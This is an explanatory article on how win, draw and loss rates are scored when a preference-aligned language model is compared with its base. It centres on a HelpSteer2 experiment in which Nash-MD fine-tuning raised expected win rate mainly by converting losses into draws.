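# Losses Turned into Draws: Reading Win, Draw and Loss Rates When a Language Model Is Compared with Its Base

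## How an aligned model is compared with its base

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then turn it into an assistant through further stages called post-training. One of these stages, preference-based alignment, uses judgments that one answer is better than another to move the model towards the answers people prefer. To measure the effect, researchers usually pair the model's answers with other answers to the same prompts, ask a judge which answer in each pair is better, and report a win rate. Many of these comparisons end in a draw, which the usual score counts as half a win.

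### The base policy and what alignment does to it

A *policy* is a language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The user sees one answer drawn at random from that distribution, so the same prompt can yield a good answer one time and a weaker one the next. The *base policy* is the model before alignment with the method being tested, and the *aligned policy* is the model afterwards.

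The base policy in an alignment experiment has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to answer by imitating good examples. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the SFT model as the typical starting point. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead reserves "base model" for a model fresh from its first training, which continues a question with loosely related text and may never settle on an answer. Since the base policy is already a working assistant, preference training adds largely what Lambert calls "style of language and subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". A judge may therefore often have little reason to prefer one model's answer to the other's.

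The oldest widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human choices between pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to give each answer a score that predicts those choices, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The standard way to relate scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer with score a beats an answer with score b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula but trains the policy directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

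Nash methods compare answers in pairs rather than assuming that one score per answer is enough. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that takes two answers together and returns the probability that the first is preferred. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred answer. This approach can handle circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

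A model can also be aligned without changing its parameters, by choosing among its answers. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, combine this idea with the Nash approach. Their Best-of-Nash method draws a set of answers, compares every pair with a preference model, and computes a random mix of answers that, by that model's estimates, no single answer in the set beats more than half the time. Choosing among answers still produces an aligned policy in the sense used here, because it changes how likely each answer is to reach the user.

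### What the judge records

The judge may be a person or another AI model. A typical AI judge reads the prompt and two answers and replies with a letter. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), for instance, the judge compares two continuations of a passage and replies A or B for the better one, or C if they are about equally good. The judge sees every pair twice, with the texts in opposite positions, and a model wins only if both replies name it. This *order swap* guards against a judge that prefers whichever text comes first. A draw can therefore mean that the judge's two replies contradicted each other, as well as that it found the texts about equally good.

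Each comparison thus ends as a win, a draw or a loss for the policy under test. Suppose that on 100 prompts a policy wins 35, draws 40 and loses 25, or 35/40/25 for short. Its *outright win rate* is 35%, with draws counting for nothing. Its *expected win rate* (EWR) is the share of wins plus half the share of draws:

EWR = 35% + 40%/2 = 55%.

An expected win rate of 50% means that wins and losses are equal, whatever the number of draws.

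AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks with AI judges, give half credit for draws, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes, and Hosseini and colleagues do the same for their headline results. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that the only measures of a model that respect both the preferences in pairwise data and how often the model gives each answer are forms of win rate. But their setting has just two labels, one for each answer, so it doesn't allow for draws. Evaluators add the half point, and there are other ways to score draws.

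The choice matters for gains of the size that researchers report. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collects 53 win-rate comparisons from published papers and finds a median claimed improvement of 7.0 points. When a draw counts as half a win, a policy can gain 7 points on 100 prompts by turning 7 losses into wins, or by turning 14 losses into draws with no additional wins.

### Comparison through a common opponent

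To see which of these happened, one needs the rates from before and after alignment. A *common-opponent comparison* supplies both. The judge compares the base policy's answers with a fixed third set of answers, then compares the aligned policy's answers with the same set. Each policy gets its own win, draw and loss rates, so a reader can find the change in each by subtraction.

The fixed set of answers may come from another model. AlpacaEval 2 uses answers from one version of GPT-4, and Arena-Hard uses answers from another. The main advantage is that fewer judgments are needed. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), comparing 22 models with one another on 750 prompts required 173,250 judgments per judge, against 16,500 for comparing them all with a single opponent. The fixed set may also come with the dataset. Hosseini and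 colleagues judge every policy against reference answers. On UltraFeedback, a collection of instruction-following prompts, their base policy had an expected win rate of 23.9%, and the aligned policy, Best-of-Nash, had 48.8%. The aligned policy still lost to the reference answers more often than it won, but it improved on the base by about 25 points. In this design, 50% means parity with the opponent, and the base has its own score.

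The size of the improvement depends on the opponent. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes a Nash method applied in several rounds to a small Mistral model. Against GPT-4o, the win rate (adjusted for answer length) rose from 6.77% for the base to 18.44% after the third round and was still rising. Against an older GPT-4, it fell from 38.67% after the second round to 38.20% after the third. These are single runs and the drop may be noise, but the third round appears to help only against GPT-4o.

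A very strong or very weak opponent also wastes judgments. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in their set, as the opponent, it beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the others.

Two models' scores against a common opponent may also disagree with the result of comparing them directly. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human assessors compared a baseline model with two tuned versions, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version won a nominally smaller share of its comparisons with the baseline than the SFT-only version did, yet it came out ahead when the two tuned versions were compared directly. That direct lead was statistically inconclusive, so chance could explain the reversal, but a reversal can also exist in the true win rates. Munos and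 colleagues give an example in which three policies pick numbers at random and the higher number wins. The first picks from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second with probability 5/9, but the second beats the third with probability 5/9, while the first does so with probability only 4/9.

### Comparison head-to-head

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a third-party opponent when there is a natural one. When testing an alignment method, the natural opponent is the base policy. In a *head-to-head comparison*, the judge sees one answer from the aligned policy and one from the base, so the result directly shows which one the judge prefers.

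This design is common too. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) compares a tuned model with its own base, using an order swap and half credit for draws. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) has GPT-4 compare aligned models with the SFT baseline. It gives one percentage for each, so readers can't recover the win, draw and loss rates. For example, a model trained with DPO on human labels scored 43.9% on one dataset and 55.7% on another.

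Even with all three rates, a head-to-head comparison has no baseline from before alignment. Suppose the aligned policy scores 20/68/12 against its base, an expected win rate of 54%. (These numbers and those in the table below are invented.) The 20 wins are not necessarily 20 prompts on which alignment made the answer better, because the base would also win some comparisons against itself. If the judge compares two answers sampled independently from the base, one will sometimes be better by chance.

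The right "before" result therefore comes from judging the base against itself, with the same prompts, judge and sampling settings. Wins and losses must be equal on average because the two sides are interchangeable. If the judge favours one position, this requires an order swap. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the win rate of a reference policy against itself at exactly 0.5. The share of draws, D%, is not known in advance. The win, draw and loss rates are (100 − D)/2, D and (100 − D)/2, and the expected win rate is 50% for every value of D.

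Say the base against itself gives 20/60/20. Then alignment has changed 20/60/20 into 20/68/12. The total of wins is the same as before, though the winning prompts may be different ones. Losses are down by 8 and draws are up by 8, and the whole gain of 4 points comes from there. With a different share of draws in the base's comparison with itself, the same head-to-head result means something else:

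| Base against itself | Aligned against base | Change in wins | Change in draws | Change in losses | Gain in EWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/60/20 | 20/68/12 | 0 | +8 | −8 | +4 |
| 30/40/30 | 20/68/12 | −10 | +28 | −18 | +4 |
| 0/100/0 | 20/68/12 | +20 | −32 | +12 | +4 |

The result in the last row occurs in practice when the base always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as a model does when it always picks the most probable next word. Two copies of the base then produce identical answers, and a consistent judge that compares them in both orders can only return a draw.

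Between these extremes, the share of draws depends on how the answers are generated and how the judge compares them. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) made closely related models share the same random numbers while they generated text, and draws between a compressed version of a model and the original rose by 24%. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored candidate answers one at a time gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, whereas asking directly which of two answers was better almost always produced a winner. D has no standard value, so finding it requires running the comparison.

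Beirami and colleagues give an example small enough for the "before" to be worked out exactly. Their base gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better than the other. Against itself, this base wins 25% of the time, draws 50% and loses 25%. Best-of-n sampling with a large n almost always finds the better answer, so the losses become wins and the draw rate stays the same. The result is 50% wins, 50% draws and no losses, for an expected win rate of 75%.

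The expected win rate can rise because a model wins more often or because some of its losses become draws. Hosseini and colleagues report a fine-tuned model whose gain came largely from losses that became draws, and they treat this as a weaker result than a gain in outright wins. Whether it is weaker depends on what a draw stands for and what the user needs. Someone who mainly wants to avoid bad answers may value 8 fewer losses in 100, while someone who paid for training to get better answers may see little improvement.

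## The experiment that reported losses turning into draws

Hosseini and colleagues wanted to show that choosing among a model's answers can align it well without any training. The fine-tuned model whose losses became draws was a baseline in their appendix, meant to show what training with the same preference model would achieve. On prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset about general helpfulness, fine-tuning raised the base policy's expected win rate from 34.2% to 41.5% and its outright win rate from 13% to 14%. Two methods that chose among the base policy's answers more than doubled the outright win rate.

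### What a Nash policy is

All three methods are meant to approximate a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time according to a preference model. P(y ≻ y′ | x) is that model's estimate of the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for prompt x. P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) sum to 1, so an answer scores 1/2 against itself. The model has no separate outcome for a draw, so a near-tie appears only as a probability close to 1/2.

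One policy's score against another is the average of these probabilities over the answers that the two policies give. A Nash policy is the one whose worst score against any opponent is as high as possible:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Because the two sides are interchangeable, this worst score is exactly 1/2.

Munos and colleagues give an example of why such a policy may need to mix its answers. Three equally large groups of people judge answers A, B and C. The first group always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. Overall, B beats A with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and by the same sum A beats C and C beats B. A policy that always gives one answer therefore loses two-thirds of the time to a policy that always gives the answer that beats it. A policy that gives each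 answer a third of the time scores 1/2 against any of these policies. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a policy trained only to maximise a reward model's score will always give the same answer.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a Nash policy, called a von Neumann winner in older literature, exists even when preferences are circular. When one answer beats all the others, the Nash policy gives that answer every time.

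### Fine-tuning with Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to reach a Nash policy by training. ("MD" stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method.) The version for language models repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt at random.
2. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from an opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the policy before training.
3. Ask the preference model how likely people are to prefer the current policy's answer.
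4. Make that answer more likely if the probability is above 1/2 and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

The blend multiplies the two policies' probabilities together:

opponent(y) ∝ current(y)^(1−β) × start(y)^β.

When the mixture coefficient β is 0, the policy trains against itself and may cycle without improving. When β is 1, it trains against the fixed starting model and may learn to beat that model without becoming good in general. In the original experiments on summarising posts, a policy trained with β = 1 lost about 84% of its comparisons with one trained with β = 0.125.

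The convergence proof covers an idealised form of Nash-MD, which solves a full optimisation problem at every step. Hosseini and colleagues used the practical version, Nash-MD-PG, which takes a single gradient step instead.

### Choosing among 64 answers

In this experiment Best-of-Nash drew 64 answers per prompt, which makes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs for the preference model to compare. To work out its random mix, it looks for probabilities q₁ to q₆₄, one for each answer, that make v as large as possible while satisfying

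Σⱼ qⱼ P(yⱼ ≻ yᵢ) ≥ v for every answer i.

The mix must score at least v against each of the 64 answers. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

Hosseini and colleagues found that 73.8% of their 64-answer samples contained an answer that beat each of the other 63. In those cases, Best-of-Nash always returns that answer instead of mixing several. A simpler rule, which picks the answer with the highest average score against the rest, did almost as well. With an 8-billion-parameter base model on HelpSteer2, its expected win rate was 67.9%, compared with 68.8% for Best-of-Nash. Most of the benefit in this data therefore seems to come from having many answers and a good way to compare them, rather than from the equilibrium.

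Nash Mirror Descent has a similar name to Nash-MD, but like Best-of-Nash, it involves no training. It uses the same 64 answers and 2,016 comparisons but replaces the linear program with repeated reweighting. Every answer starts with probability 1/64. In each round, the algorithm computes how well each answer scores against the current mix, multiplies the answer's weight by e^score, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. An answer that scores 0.7 thus gains a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, over one that scores 0.5. The algorithm then applies the same scores again, as a guess at the next round's scores, to get the next round's mix. It outputs the average of the mixes from all rounds. Each round takes time proportional to the square of the number of answers, while the linear program's time grows as that number to the power 3.5, so Nash Mirror Descent is much faster for large samples.

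Hosseini and colleagues prove that both methods come close to a Nash policy if the preference model is accurate and the sample is large enough. But for a language model, the required sample is very large. If the preference model's typical error is 0.1, 64 samples meet the theorem's condition only when the base policy has at most five possible answers to the prompt. The case for using these methods on real text therefore depends on the experiments. Both methods are also limited to what the base policy produces, so if all 64 answers are poor, the result will be poor too.

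### The comparison on HelpSteer2

The base policy was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. All three methods used the same preference model, LLaMA3-PM, which has 8 billion parameters. Nash-MD trained the base for one epoch (one pass through the training prompts) with a learning rate of 0.000002, a penalty coefficient of 0.01, a mixture coefficient of 0.5 and a sampling temperature of 0.7. Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent each chose among 64 answers from the untrained base.

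The judge was a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. As on UltraFeedback, the common opponent was a set of reference answers from the dataset. These were probably the answers that human annotators had preferred, since another HelpSteer2 experiment in the same appendix used those as its reference.

The judge was instructed to decide which answer followed the request better and was more helpful, correct, coherent and appropriately detailed, without letting length, order or stylistic flourishes affect the decision. It had to reply with a single letter, A or B, so it could not call a tie. Every draw in this experiment therefore means that the judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both before and after the answers were swapped. For the base policy, this happened in 42.3% of comparisons.

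The table gives the results. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the standard error of the expected win rate (the typical size of the error due to chance), assuming 100 comparisons per row.

| Policy | Win | Draw | Loss | EWR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% | 3.5 points |
| Nash-MD (fine-tuned) | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% | 3.2 points |
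| Best-of-Nash | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 3.8 points |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 33.0% | 38.0% | 29.0% | 52.0% | 3.9 points |

Hosseini and colleagues write that Nash-MD's gain "comes largely from converting losses into draws" and that its outright win rate does not increase, while the other two methods do raise the win rate. They conclude that, at this model size and training budget, choosing among answers makes better use of the preference model than fine-tuning on it does. They present their methods as a strong alternative that needs no training.

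The table fits this description, but it contains only totals, so it can't show whether the prompts that became draws were the ones the base had lost. The three aligned policies also lose about equally often, between 28% and 31% of the time, which the authors don't discuss. Fine-tuning therefore did nearly as well as the other methods at reducing losses to the reference answers, and their advantage over it is almost entirely in wins.

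### Two versions of the Nash-MD result

The paper's text and its table disagree about the fine-tuned model. The text gives an expected win rate of 40.5% and a draw rate of 59.0%, where the table has 41.5% and 55.0%. The text doesn't state a win rate, but its two figures imply one:

40.5% − 59.0%/2 = 11.0%.

That leaves 30.0% for losses, so the text describes a result of 11/59/30 and the table one of 14/55/31.

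The authors' statement that the win rate "does not increase" fits the figures in the text, where wins fall from 13% to 11%, better than those in the table, where wins rise by a point. The authors may have rerun the evaluation and updated only the table, but they don't explain the difference. Both versions show fewer losses, more draws and roughly the same number of wins. The expected win rate rises by 7.3 points with the table's figures and 6.3 with the text's. The calculations below use the table.

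### How much could be chance

The main experiments in the paper use 100 prompts per dataset, and the appendix doesn't give a separate number for this comparison. The three aligned policies have whole-number percentages, as 100 comparisons would produce. The base policy's figures can't come from 100 comparisons but fit 300, with 39 wins, 127 draws and 134 losses, which could mean three sampled answers for each of 100 prompts.

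To find the standard error, count each comparison as 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The variance of a single comparison is then

win rate + draw rate/4 − EWR².

For Nash-MD, the variance is 0.14 + 0.55/4 − 0.415² = 0.105. Its square root is 0.324, and dividing that by √100 gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The same calculation gives 3.5 points for the base. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.5²), or about 4.7 points.

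The gain of 7.3 points is about 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +17 points. If the base's score is treated as resting on 300 independent comparisons, the gain is about 1.9 standard errors. But several answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, so the true figure would lie between 1.5 and 1.9. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they treat a difference as real, and this gain falls a little short.

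The individual rates can be checked in the same way, again with 100 comparisons per row:

| Change from base to Nash-MD | Size | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | +1.0 points | 4.8 points | 0.2 |
| Draws | +12.7 points | 7.0 points | 1.8 |
| Losses | −13.7 points | 6.8 points | 2.0 |

The fall in losses has better support than the gain in expected win rate. The experiment was too small to show whether the win rate changed. The measured rate rose by 1.0 point with a standard error of 4.8, which is compatible with a true increase of up to about 10 points or a decrease of up to about 8.

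The evidence that the other two methods differ from Nash-MD is stronger. Best-of-Nash won 15 points more often than Nash-MD, which is 2.6 standard errors, and Nash Mirror Descent won 19 points more often, which is more than 3. Both also beat the base policy's expected win rate by more than 3 standard errors. The 1.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

These calculations treat each policy's results as a separate sample. If all four policies answered the same prompts, as seems likely, comparing them prompt by prompt would probably give smaller errors, but the paper does not include the records needed to do this.

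### Whether fine-tuning had a fair chance

More prompts would reduce the sampling error but would not show how much the result depends on this particular training run. The model learns from answers it samples at random during training, so a second run with the same settings could end up with a different balance of wins and draws. The paper reports one run, on one small model, with one judge. That is enough to show that an expected win rate can rise in a real evaluation with hardly any change in measured wins, but not that fine-tuning in general, or Nash-MD in particular, tends to work this way.

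The experiment may also have used a weak version of Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps and tried nine mixture coefficients and four penalty strengths. Their best model, with a mixture coefficient of 0.125, won 63% of comparisons against a model trained with 0.5, the value used in the HelpSteer2 experiment. A judge that had to pick a winner preferred the best model to its starting point 98% of the time. That was a different model on a single task, summarisation, so the number would probably differ on HelpSteer2. But these results show that Nash-MD can produce far more than a slight improvement and that its settings matter. Hosseini and colleagues report only one group of settings and don't mention a search for better ones.

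It is less clear that more training would have helped. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model for ten epochs with several Nash methods and compared each result head-to-head with the starting model, using the same preference model that had guided the training. Nash-MD-PG, in the version from Hugging Face's widely used TRL library, never exceeded a win rate of about 55%. Their own implementation of Nash-MD, which uses a different training objective, reached about 73% and won roughly 70% of direct comparisons with the TRL version. The implementation made a large difference in that experiment, and the weaker one still lagged after ten epochs.

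Hosseini and colleagues don't name the software they used, so the weakness of the TRL version may or may not apply to their baseline. They trained for one epoch instead of the three that Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer* documentation gives as the default, but with a learning rate four times the default. These differences partly offset each other, so the training was not obviously too short by the library's standards. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, list several successors to the original approach that could also serve as comparisons, including the one by Zhou and colleagues.

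Another result in the same paper suggests that fine-tuning can do better. On the summarisation dataset TLDR, Hosseini and colleagues compared their methods with an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with DPO. Best-of-Nash improved steadily from 62.9% with one answer to 73.5% with 64, and only then approached the DPO model's score. They left this model out of the comparisons on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback because its training data included them. The large gap between fine-tuning and choosing among answers therefore comes from the smallest model and a single fine-tuning run.

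Nash-MD needs extra computation only during training, and afterwards the model writes one answer per prompt as usual. Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent need no training, but for every prompt they generate 64 answers and make 2,016 comparisons with a preference model about 13 times the size of the base. Using a smaller preference model might reduce this computation, since one with 0.4 billion parameters gave similar results to LLaMA3-PM on TLDR. The HelpSteer2 comparison does not give the methods equal computation, so it can't settle which approach makes better use of a given amount.

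## What the expected win rate counts and what it hides

Nash-MD could gain about 7 points of expected win rate with almost no extra wins because a drop in the loss rate raises the expected win rate as much as an equal rise in the win rate does.

### Wins minus losses

Let W, D and L be the shares of wins, draws and losses. They sum to 1, so D = 1 − W − L, and substituting this into the definition removes the draws:

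EWR = W + D/2 = W + (1 − W − L)/2 = 1/2 + (W − L)/2.

The expected win rate is therefore the lead of wins over losses, rescaled so that a lead of zero gives 50%. From one policy to another, it changes by

change in EWR = (change in W − change in L)/2.

Turning a loss into a draw therefore earns exactly as much as turning a draw into a win: half a point on 100 prompts.

Very different results can have the same expected win rate. Nash-MD's 41.5% shows only that losses exceed wins by 17 points. The measured result was 14% wins, 55% draws and 31% losses, but 41.5/0/58.5 or 0/83/17 would have given the same score. This also happens in real evaluations. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of supplying an AI agent with "skills", packaged instructions and scripts for particular jobs. One system had 8 wins,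 10 draws and 6 losses on visual design tasks, and 10 wins, 6 draws and 8 losses on web tasks. Its expected win rate is 54.2% on both.

Even a large rise in the expected win rate doesn't guarantee more wins. For their 8-billion-parameter base model on HelpSteer2, Hosseini and colleagues give only expected win rates, 44.1% for the base and 68.8% for Best-of-Nash. A change from 44.1% wins, no draws and 55.9% losses to 37.6% wins, 62.4% draws and no losses would produce exactly these scores with fewer wins. This extreme case is unlikely, given how many wins the same method added on the smaller model, but the scores don't rule it out.

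The identity implies that a policy with score s has a win rate between 2s − 1 (or zero, if s is below 50%) and s. A rise from s to t therefore proves an increase in wins only if 2t − 1 is greater than s, which means that the policy has closed more than half the distance from its old score to 100%. A policy that starts at 44.1% would need to score above 72%, and one that starts at 50%, the score of a base policy against itself, would need to score above 75%.

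### Where the gains on HelpSteer2 came from

With all three rates, the identity splits each gain into a part from more wins and a part from fewer losses. The changes below are in points, relative to the base policy.

| Policy | Change in wins | Change in losses | Gain in EWR | Share of gain from fewer losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | +1.0 | −13.7 | +7.35 | 93% |
| Best-of-Nash | +16.0 | −16.7 | +16.35 | 51% |
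| Nash Mirror Descent | +20.0 | −15.7 | +17.85 | 44% |

Best-of-Nash's draw rate rose only from 42.3% to 43.0%. Its totals look as if losses had turned directly into wins, in which case the gain always comes equally from more wins and fewer losses. Nash Mirror Descent drew less often than the base, so more than half of its gain came from more wins.

The 93% for Nash-MD is a rough figure because the change in wins has a standard error of 4.8 points. If the true change in wins were +10 points instead of +1, with the same fall in losses, the share would be 58%. With the other version of the result, 11/59/30, the share would be above 100%, because wins fell and cancelled part of the gain from fewer losses.

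### Giving a draw a different weight

The half point is a choice, and a weight w between 0 and 1 can take its place:

score = W + wD.

With w = 0 this is the outright win rate, with w = 1/2 it is the expected win rate, and with w = 1 it is the share of comparisons not lost. In percentage points, the four policies score:

- Base policy: 13.0 + 42.3w
- Nash-MD: 14.0 + 55.0w
- Best-of-Nash: 29.0 + 43.0w
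- Nash Mirror Descent: 33.0 + 38.0w

If a draw counts as a fraction w of a win, Nash-MD's gain over the base is 1.0 + 12.7w, which ranges from 1.0 point when draws count for nothing to 13.7 points when they count as wins. Best-of-Nash's gain is 16.0 + 0.7w, so it stays between 16.0 and 16.7 points. The weight a reader gives to draws therefore barely affects the result for Best-of-Nash, but it can change whether fine-tuning with Nash-MD seems to have achieved almost nothing or nearly as much as the other methods.

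The gain can also be written as

(1 − w) × (rise in wins) + w × (fall in losses),

so w is the importance of avoiding losses relative to gaining wins. A policy that wins more and loses less improves at every w. All three aligned policies do so on the figures in the table. On the other version of its result, Nash-MD would score below the base for any w under 0.12.

Best-of-Nash beats Nash-MD at every w, but its lead shrinks from 15 points at w = 0 to 9 at w = 1/2 and 3 at w = 1. With 100 comparisons per policy, these leads are about 2.6, 1.8 and 0.5 standard errors, so the evidence that Best-of-Nash is better depends on valuing wins above draws. Best-of-Nash trails Nash Mirror Descent by 4 points at w = 0 and overtakes it once w exceeds 0.8. The gap never exceeds 4 points, and its standard error is about 6 at both w = 0 and w = 1, so a repeat of the experiment could easily move the crossing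 point or remove it.

### When a draw deserves more or less than half

One way to choose w is to compare how much worse a loss is than a draw with how much better a win is than a draw. If the first difference is k times the second, then w = k/(1 + k). This gives w = 1/2 when k = 1, 2/3 when k = 2 and 0.8 when k = 4. On the measured rates, someone would therefore prefer Best-of-Nash to Nash Mirror Descent only if they thought k was greater than 4.

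Giving draws a high weight makes sense when the opponent's answers are already good enough. If a service explains how to take a medicine, an answer slightly better than a sound reference helps little, but a worse one could hurt someone. A company replacing an expensive model with a cheap one may also want only answers as good as the old ones.

The argument from harm works only if the losses include the harmful answers. The HelpSteer2 judge weighed several qualities at once, so some losing answers may have been correct but too brief. If so, counting every loss as a harm would overstate how much harm fine-tuning prevented. A direct measure of harmful answers would be a better guide to this than a higher w.

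A low weight on draws suits someone who uses extra resources to get a better answer. If the answer that Best-of-Nash chooses only draws with the base model's answer, the extra computation has brought no improvement. The weight can even be zero, as for a writer who asks two systems for a draft and keeps the better one. The second system helps this writer only when it wins, and otherwise the writer loses only the time spent reading its draft.

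Counting a draw as half a win has a separate justification when the judge sees each pair in both orders and must choose A or B each time. A win then means two verdicts for the policy, a draw means one and a loss means none. Nash-MD's 14 wins and 55 draws give it 28 + 55 = 83 of 200 verdicts, or 41.5%, which is its expected win rate. Half credit here follows from counting verdicts, so it doesn't depend on what a draw is worth to a user. If the judge can declare a tie, half credit is instead the average score the policy would get if a fair coin settled every draw.

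### How recent papers score draws

Evaluators do not agree on how to count draws. Li and colleagues record a draw, and give each system 0.5, if the judge's verdicts conflict when the order of the responses is swapped.

When ties count for neither side, a system can have a win rate below 50% without being behind. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) counts ties this way. It compares systems that propose research ideas by running the ideas and measuring the results, so its ties are equal benchmark scores rather than a judge's verdicts. It rounds scores to three decimals first, so that extra digits in its own runs can't break a tie with a published result. On one biomedical task, five of the seven entries had a perfect score because the data leaked the answers, and the paper leaves that task out of its win rates. If the task had been included, each of the five would have won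 only 2 of its 6 comparisons, a win rate of 33%. Counting each tie as half a win would have given 67%.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, discard pairs where the judge's verdicts conflict when the response order is swapped, then divide the wins by the number of pairs left. A pair that the judge calls a tie in both orders stays in the denominator. On HelpSteer2 every draw comes from conflicting verdicts, so this rule gives the share of wins among decided comparisons, W/(W + L).

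The table applies these conventions to the four policies and adds the share not lost.

| Policy | Ties for neither side: W | Ties split: W + D/2 | Conflicts discarded: W/(W + L) | Not lost: W + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 13.0% | 34.2% | 22.5% | 55.3% |
| Nash-MD | 14.0% | 41.5% | 31.1% | 69.0% |
| Best-of-Nash | 29.0% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 72.0% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 33.0% | 52.0% | 53.2% | 71.0% |

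Discarding draws still rewards a model for turning losses into draws, because each discarded comparison shrinks the denominator. Nash-MD gains 8.6 points under this rule, compared with 7.35 under half credit. Its 14 wins are a larger share of 45 decided comparisons than the base's 13 are of 57.7.

The larger gain is also less certain. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (Kronthaler, Schwenkglenks and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of p, the share of wins among n decided comparisons, as p(1 − p)/n. With 100 comparisons per policy, the 8.6-point gain has a standard error of 8.8 points, so the gain is about 1 standard error, compared with 1.5 when draws get half credit.

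The share of wins among decided comparisons also has a simple relation to the expected win rate:

EWR − 1/2 = (1 − D)(p − 1/2).

Draws pull the expected win rate towards 50%, so they raise it for a policy that loses more often than it wins. If the judge had contradicted itself at random on more of the base policy's comparisons, making 55% of them draws, wins and losses would have shrunk in the same proportion, to about 10.1% and 34.9%. The expected win rate would then have risen from 34.2% to 37.6%, a rise nearly half as large as Nash-MD's gain, without any change in the answers.

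Another approach is to record how strongly the judge prefers an answer. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, use five verdicts to compare sets of hypotheses written by language models. An answer gets 1 if it is significantly better, 0.75 if better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 if worse and 0 if significantly worse. They judge each pair in both orders and average the two scores. If the judge strongly prefers an answer in one order and mildly prefers its rival in the other, the answer gets (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. An order swap that recorded only wins, draws and losses would count this as a draw.

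The HelpSteer2 judge gave only a letter, so its results can't be regraded exactly. If every agreed verdict had been a mild preference and every draw had scored 0.5, the base would have scored 42.1% and Nash-MD 45.8%, which halves the gain. All the rules in the table treat a narrow win and a clear one alike, and graded verdicts address this weakness. But the spacing of the grades is also a choice, like the half point for a draw, and "significantly better" may not be worth exactly twice as much above a tie as "better".

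### The same dispute in clinical trials

Medical statisticians also disagree about ties. Many heart trials follow several outcomes of unequal importance, such as death and hospital admission. The win ratio, introduced in 2012, handles them by comparing every treated patient with every control patient. The one who lived longer wins. If neither died while both were under observation, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins. If neither was admitted, the pair ties.

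Trials then summarise the wins, ties and losses in three main ways:

- Win ratio: W/L
- Win odds: (W + D/2)/(L + D/2)
- Net benefit, or win difference: W − L

Two of these are the expected win rate on another scale. The net benefit equals 2 × EWR − 1. The win odds equal EWR/(1 − EWR), a relation that Scheidegger, Wandel and Mütze (2026), in *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds*, use to carry over statistical methods developed for the half-credit score. The win ratio corresponds to discarding draws, since it is the odds of winning a decided comparison. On HelpSteer2 the three measures give:

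| Policy | Win ratio | Win odds | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.29 | 0.52 | −31.7 points |
| Nash-MD | 0.45 | 0.71 | −17.0 points |
| Best-of-Nash | 1.04 | 1.02 | +1.0 points |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 1.14 | 1.08 | +4.0 points |

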